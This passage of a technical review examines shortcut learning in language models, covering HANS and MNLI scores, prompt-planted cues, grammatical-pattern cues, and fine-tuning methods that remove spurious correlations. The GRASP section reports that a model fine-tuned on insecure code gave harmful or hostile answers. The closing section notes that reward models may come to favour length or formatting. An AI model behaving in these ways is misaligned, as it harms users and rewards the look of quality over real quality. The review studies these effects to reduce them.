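| Model and prompt | Ordinary MNLI | Negation added | Entailed constituents | Non-entailed constituents |
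|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 85.6 | 54.3 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3 | 58.3 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, answer only | 76.2 | 53.1 | 77.9 | 47.2 |
| Gemini-Pro, step by step | 72.7 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 58.9 |
| LLaMA2 13B, answer only | 54.3 | 54.6 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA2 13B, step by step | 56.3 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA2 70B, answer only | 57.7 | 52.4 | 77.8 | 34.9 |
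| LLaMA2 70B, step by step | 60.3 | 56.6 | 72.0 | 25.3 |

Adding a phrase with a negation word, such as "green is not red", to the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points. The model also predicted contradiction more often, as we would expect if it treated negation as a cue. But repeated phrases without a negation word lowered its accuracy by 18 points, to 67.4%, so much of the loss may come from the odd wording. A strict reader could also answer "neutral", because a premise about something else gives no reason to conclude that green is not red.

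GPT-4 did far better on HANS than BERT had. It correctly labelled every non-entailed pair in the lexical overlap part and 73.5% of those in the subsequence part. LLaMA2 13B behaved more like BERT, labelling almost every pair in the constituent part as entailed.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. GPT-4's results on constituents support this, since its accuracy rose by 14 points on non-entailed pairs and hardly changed on entailed ones. But on non-entailed subsequences, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

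LLaMA2 13B's rise from 0.8% to 41.7% on non-entailed constituents is misleading, because its accuracy on entailed constituents fell by 42 points. Its average over the two labels was 48% with either prompt. Reasoning made the model predict entailment less often, but did not make it better at telling when a constituent follows from the premise. McCoy and colleagues' extra training had a similar effect on BERT for sentence types it had not seen.

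A model's written reasoning can also follow the heuristic. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them, Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis restated the same idea.

### Do larger models rely more on cues?

Yuan and colleagues also claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they are prompted to reason. Their scores for LLaMA2 on the non-entailed HANS pairs only partly support this. All the scores below come from prompting for an answer alone.

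| Examples in prompt | Part of HANS | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lexical overlap | 40.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| None | Subsequence | 46.4 | 6.0 | 53.8 |
| None | Constituent | 25.4 | 0.8 | 34.9 |
| Three | Lexical overlap | 75.3 | 48.5 | 3.6 |
| Three | Subsequence | 59.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Three | Constituent | 33.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 |

Without examples, the largest model did best on subsequences and constituents, and size made almost no difference on lexical overlap. With three examples, accuracy fell steadily as model size increased, and the 70B model labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailed.

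Results for the newer LLaMA3 models are also mixed. Without examples or reasoning, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered accuracy on non-entailed constituents from 40.1% to 11.1% and on non-entailed subsequences from 48.3% to 39.9%. It raised accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 89.2% to 96.8%.

Song and colleagues report that several other studies found more shortcut use in larger models. One possible reason they give is that larger models are better at learning a new link between inputs and labels from the examples in a prompt, which would also make them quicker to learn a misleading link. This explanation fits the LLaMA2 results with three examples, but it cannot explain the LLaMA3 results without examples.

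### Cues in the examples

An earlier study by Tang and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Can Be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in the prompt's examples. According to Yuan and colleagues, it used simple triggers such as letters and signs, and found that GPT-2 and OPT could pick up such shortcuts from a prompt and do worse as a result. Similar experiments plant a word in a fine-tuning set, but here the link between cue and label exists only in the prompt, so a user can remove it by choosing other examples.

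Ordinary examples can also change how a model treats a cue. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three example pairs, taken either at random from MNLI or from the set they were about to test it on. The table shows its percentage accuracy on entailed and non-entailed HANS pairs.

| Examples | Lexical overlap, entailed / not | Subsequence, entailed / not | Constituent, entailed / not |
|---|---|---|---|
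| None | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| Three from MNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| Three from the tested set | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 |

The MNLI examples made GPT-3.5 much more likely to predict entailment. Three random pairs could hardly teach the model to link overlap with entailment, so they probably reinforced a preference it already had.

Examples from HANS itself worked better. Averaged over both labels, they raised accuracy on all three parts of HANS compared with using no examples, by 12 points on lexical overlap. The paper states that they did worse than no examples, but that is true only for non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs. These examples share sentence patterns with the test pairs, so the gain may not carry over to misleading pairs with other patterns.

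### HANS scores from 2026 and stated task rules

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports HANS scores for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 MNLI pairs. A random thousand MNLI pairs would contain, on average, fewer than one that contradicts the lexical overlap heuristic, so this training provides almost no evidence against the heuristic.

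Gao and colleagues supply the missing information as a written rule. For each training example, their method, contrastive prior steering, computes the loss on the correct label three times: L₀ for the ordinary input, L₊ with a sound rule in front, and L₋ with a misleading rule in front. It then minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

The sound rule is to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to infer entailment from shared words. The misleading rule is the opposite. Subtracting L₋ rewards the model for giving the correct label less probability under the misleading rule. The constant γ is only 0.1, which keeps this term from dominating. At test time, the input contains neither rule.

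The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that puts the sound rule before every training example. It gives accuracy in percent, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label.

| Model | Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Sound rule in input | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
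| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Contrastive | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sound rule in input | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models still got more than half of the non-entailed pairs wrong, despite scoring above 90% on MNLI. The contrastive method raised accuracy on those pairs by 8 points for LLaMA and 5 for Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy on entailed pairs. But its two rules name all three heuristics that HANS tests, so the gain shows what a developer who already knows the cue can achieve.

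These two models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering, and the step-by-step prompts in Shortcut Suite are a poor substitute for that training. These results therefore don't show how well today's strongest models do on HANS.

Two other experiments by Gao and colleagues are more like the earlier studies that planted cues. In the first, each of 200 training examples had two numbers and an answer equal to both the first number plus 2 and the second minus 2, so the examples could not show which rule was intended. A written rule specified which number to use, and the model had to learn the arithmetic from the examples. On test questions where the two rules gave different answers, LLaMA followed the intended one 96% to 100% of the time after contrastive training. After ordinary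 training, it followed the first-number rule 65.3% of the time and the second-number rule 34.7%.

In the second, LLaMA chose among five diagnoses for written cases. Half of the training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. When every suggestion in the test was wrong, accuracy was 37.0% after ordinary training, 43.7% after training with the sound rule in the input, and 45.2% after training with the contrastive method. Most of the gain therefore came from stating the rule during training. The contrastively trained model scored 68.2% without any suggestion, so a misleading suggestion still lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

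The results on toxic comments are weaker evidence about surface cues. LLaMA's F1 for the two labels, averaged over four gender groups, rose from 0.761 to 0.864 with rules against judging a comment by its gender words. It reached 0.852 with just a ten-word rule that insults and attacks are toxic, paired with its opposite. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer definition of toxicity.

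### Sentence structure as a cue to subject matter

Shaib and colleagues looked for a less obvious cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They describe a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions usually have one pattern in the training data, a model might take that pattern as a sign that the answer is a country.

To create such links, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 short statements drawn from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own neutrally worded sentence pattern, similar to "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", and the model had to supply Y.

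The test used each fact with its usual pattern and with a pattern from another subject area. It also varied the words, using synonyms, antonyms, or random words with the same parts of speech. Another version paraphrased the sentence, which changed the pattern. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the usual pattern first.

| Version of the sentence | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
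|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the training wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern came from another subject area, and it fell most for the largest model. Antonyms made almost no difference when the pattern was the usual one, so the models' answers depended little on the sentence's claim about X and Y.

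The models must have needed familiar or sensible wording as well as the grammatical pattern, because their accuracy was at most 27% on the sentences that kept the same sequence of parts of speech but used random words.

Whether using the pattern was a mistake in this experiment is also debatable. A person in the data can have both a birthplace and an occupation, and neutral wording does not indicate which is wanted, so the pattern may be the only clue. A model that answers "painter" when "Paris" is scored as correct may have learned correctly from its training data.

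Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on two tasks from a public instruction-tuning collection, NLI and judging the sentiment of tweets. Because they could not calculate how often each pattern appeared with each task in training, they counted an instruction as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words in both kinds of instruction with synonyms.

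| Model | Sentiment, familiar → unfamiliar | NLI, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the instructions. If a model answered correctly with one wording and wrongly with another, we would expect it to do better on a close variant of the first, whatever the reason. The scores show that these models are sensitive to how an instruction is phrased, but they are only weak evidence of a link between grammar and subject matter. Shaib and colleagues also acknowledge that OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on this data. They tested no reasoning models.

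### Removing weak components of a fine-tuning update

Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix of a model from W_base to W_ft. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, try to remove the part of this change that encodes a shortcut, after training has finished. They write the change as a sum of simple components, its singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_ft − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and adds to the layer's output along another direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The method keeps only the strongest components and adds them back to W_base. Sun and Troitskii hypothesize that the main patterns of a task end up in the strong components and less consistent regularities, such as surface cues, in the weak ones.

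One study fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, Quora questions and FEVER, and measured the accuracy gap between the majority group, where the surface cue helps, and the minority group, where it misleads. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components reduced this gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The reduction ranged from 23% for one model on MNLI to 68% for another on CivilComments. The abstract reports a reduction of up to fivefold, but 68% is only about threefold.

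Dropping the strongest components instead, or a random selection, gave a worse trade-off on CivilComments, so it matters which components are dropped. This doesn't prove that the weak components hold the shortcut, because dropping any part of the change also moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it may have relied less on the cue. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate these two effects for each dataset.

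In the paper's own control experiment, a marker preceded every negative film review in the training data and no positive one. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, accuracy was 51% after fine-tuning and 87% after 95% of the components were dropped. The original model scored 88% without fine-tuning, so simply undoing the fine-tuning would have worked about as well.

The method computes the components without group labels, but Sun and Troitskii chose how many to keep by looking at accuracy and the gap on data with known groups. A developer who doesn't know the cue could not choose the number this way.

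### Blocking the strongest component

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, expect the unwanted part in the opposite place, the strongest component. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way, using low-rank updates that change relatively few parameters. It then finds the strongest component uvᵀ of the change to each weight matrix, discards the fine-tuned model and starts again. This time, it removes from every gradient g the part that points along that component:

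g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever pretraining stored in that direction, but fine-tuning can no longer add to it. LEACE, by contrast, erases the cue itself.

The supporting proof assumes that an unwanted trait pushes the parameters in the same direction in every training example, while the task spreads its effect over many directions. Let α be the average strength of the trait's push, m the size of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. Apart from a noise term that shrinks with more data, the match between the strongest component and the trait is at least

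1 − 2m / (α√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the trait's push is ten times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. If the two pushes are equally strong, the guarantee falls to 0.6.

The two papers can both be right because they deal with different kinds of unwanted link. GRASP targets a trait that every example shares, such as the persona of a malicious programmer in insecure code. Word overlap and identity mentions occur in only some examples and sometimes point to the wrong label, so they may leave a weaker, less consistent trace.

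Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three such traits. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. These answers made up 59.1% of all replies, or 4.0% when incoherent replies were excluded. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, while the share of insecure code in the intended task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

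The third test used 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 before fine-tuning to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the model's financial answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.99 with GRASP.

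These tests measure how a trait spreads to unrelated topics, not whether a classifier still gets the right label when a surface cue is misleading. The proof's central assumption would also be doubtful for most NLI cues.

### Cues in preference data

Developers also train language models with reward models, which score responses to a prompt. A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. If the better response is usually longer, for instance, the reward model could learn to favour length, and the language model could then learn to write longer answers.

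*UNMASK* applied its automatic search for cues to RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better response. The search ran separately on each of the benchmark's six parts:

| Part of RewardBench2 | Cues found |
|---|---|
| Focus | Mostly length and formatting, linked to the rejected response |
| Safety | Refusal phrases, above all apologetic refusals (odds ratio 161) |
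| Ties | Length (odds ratio 2.0) |
| Math | An opening phrase in the style of a teacher |
| Factuality | Headings |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

In the safety part, every response with an apologetic refusal had the same label. But declining a harmful request is often the right response, so an apology may predict the label for the same reason that "terrible" predicts a negative film review. Length and headings are more likely to be misleading cues, because they are weak evidence of whether an answer is correct.

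*UNMASK* describes these patterns as known biases of reward models, but here it measured only the data, not a trained reward model. RewardBench2 is also a test set, so the data used to train reward models may not contain the same cues. Still, a reward model could gain accuracy on parts of the benchmark by following length or formatting.
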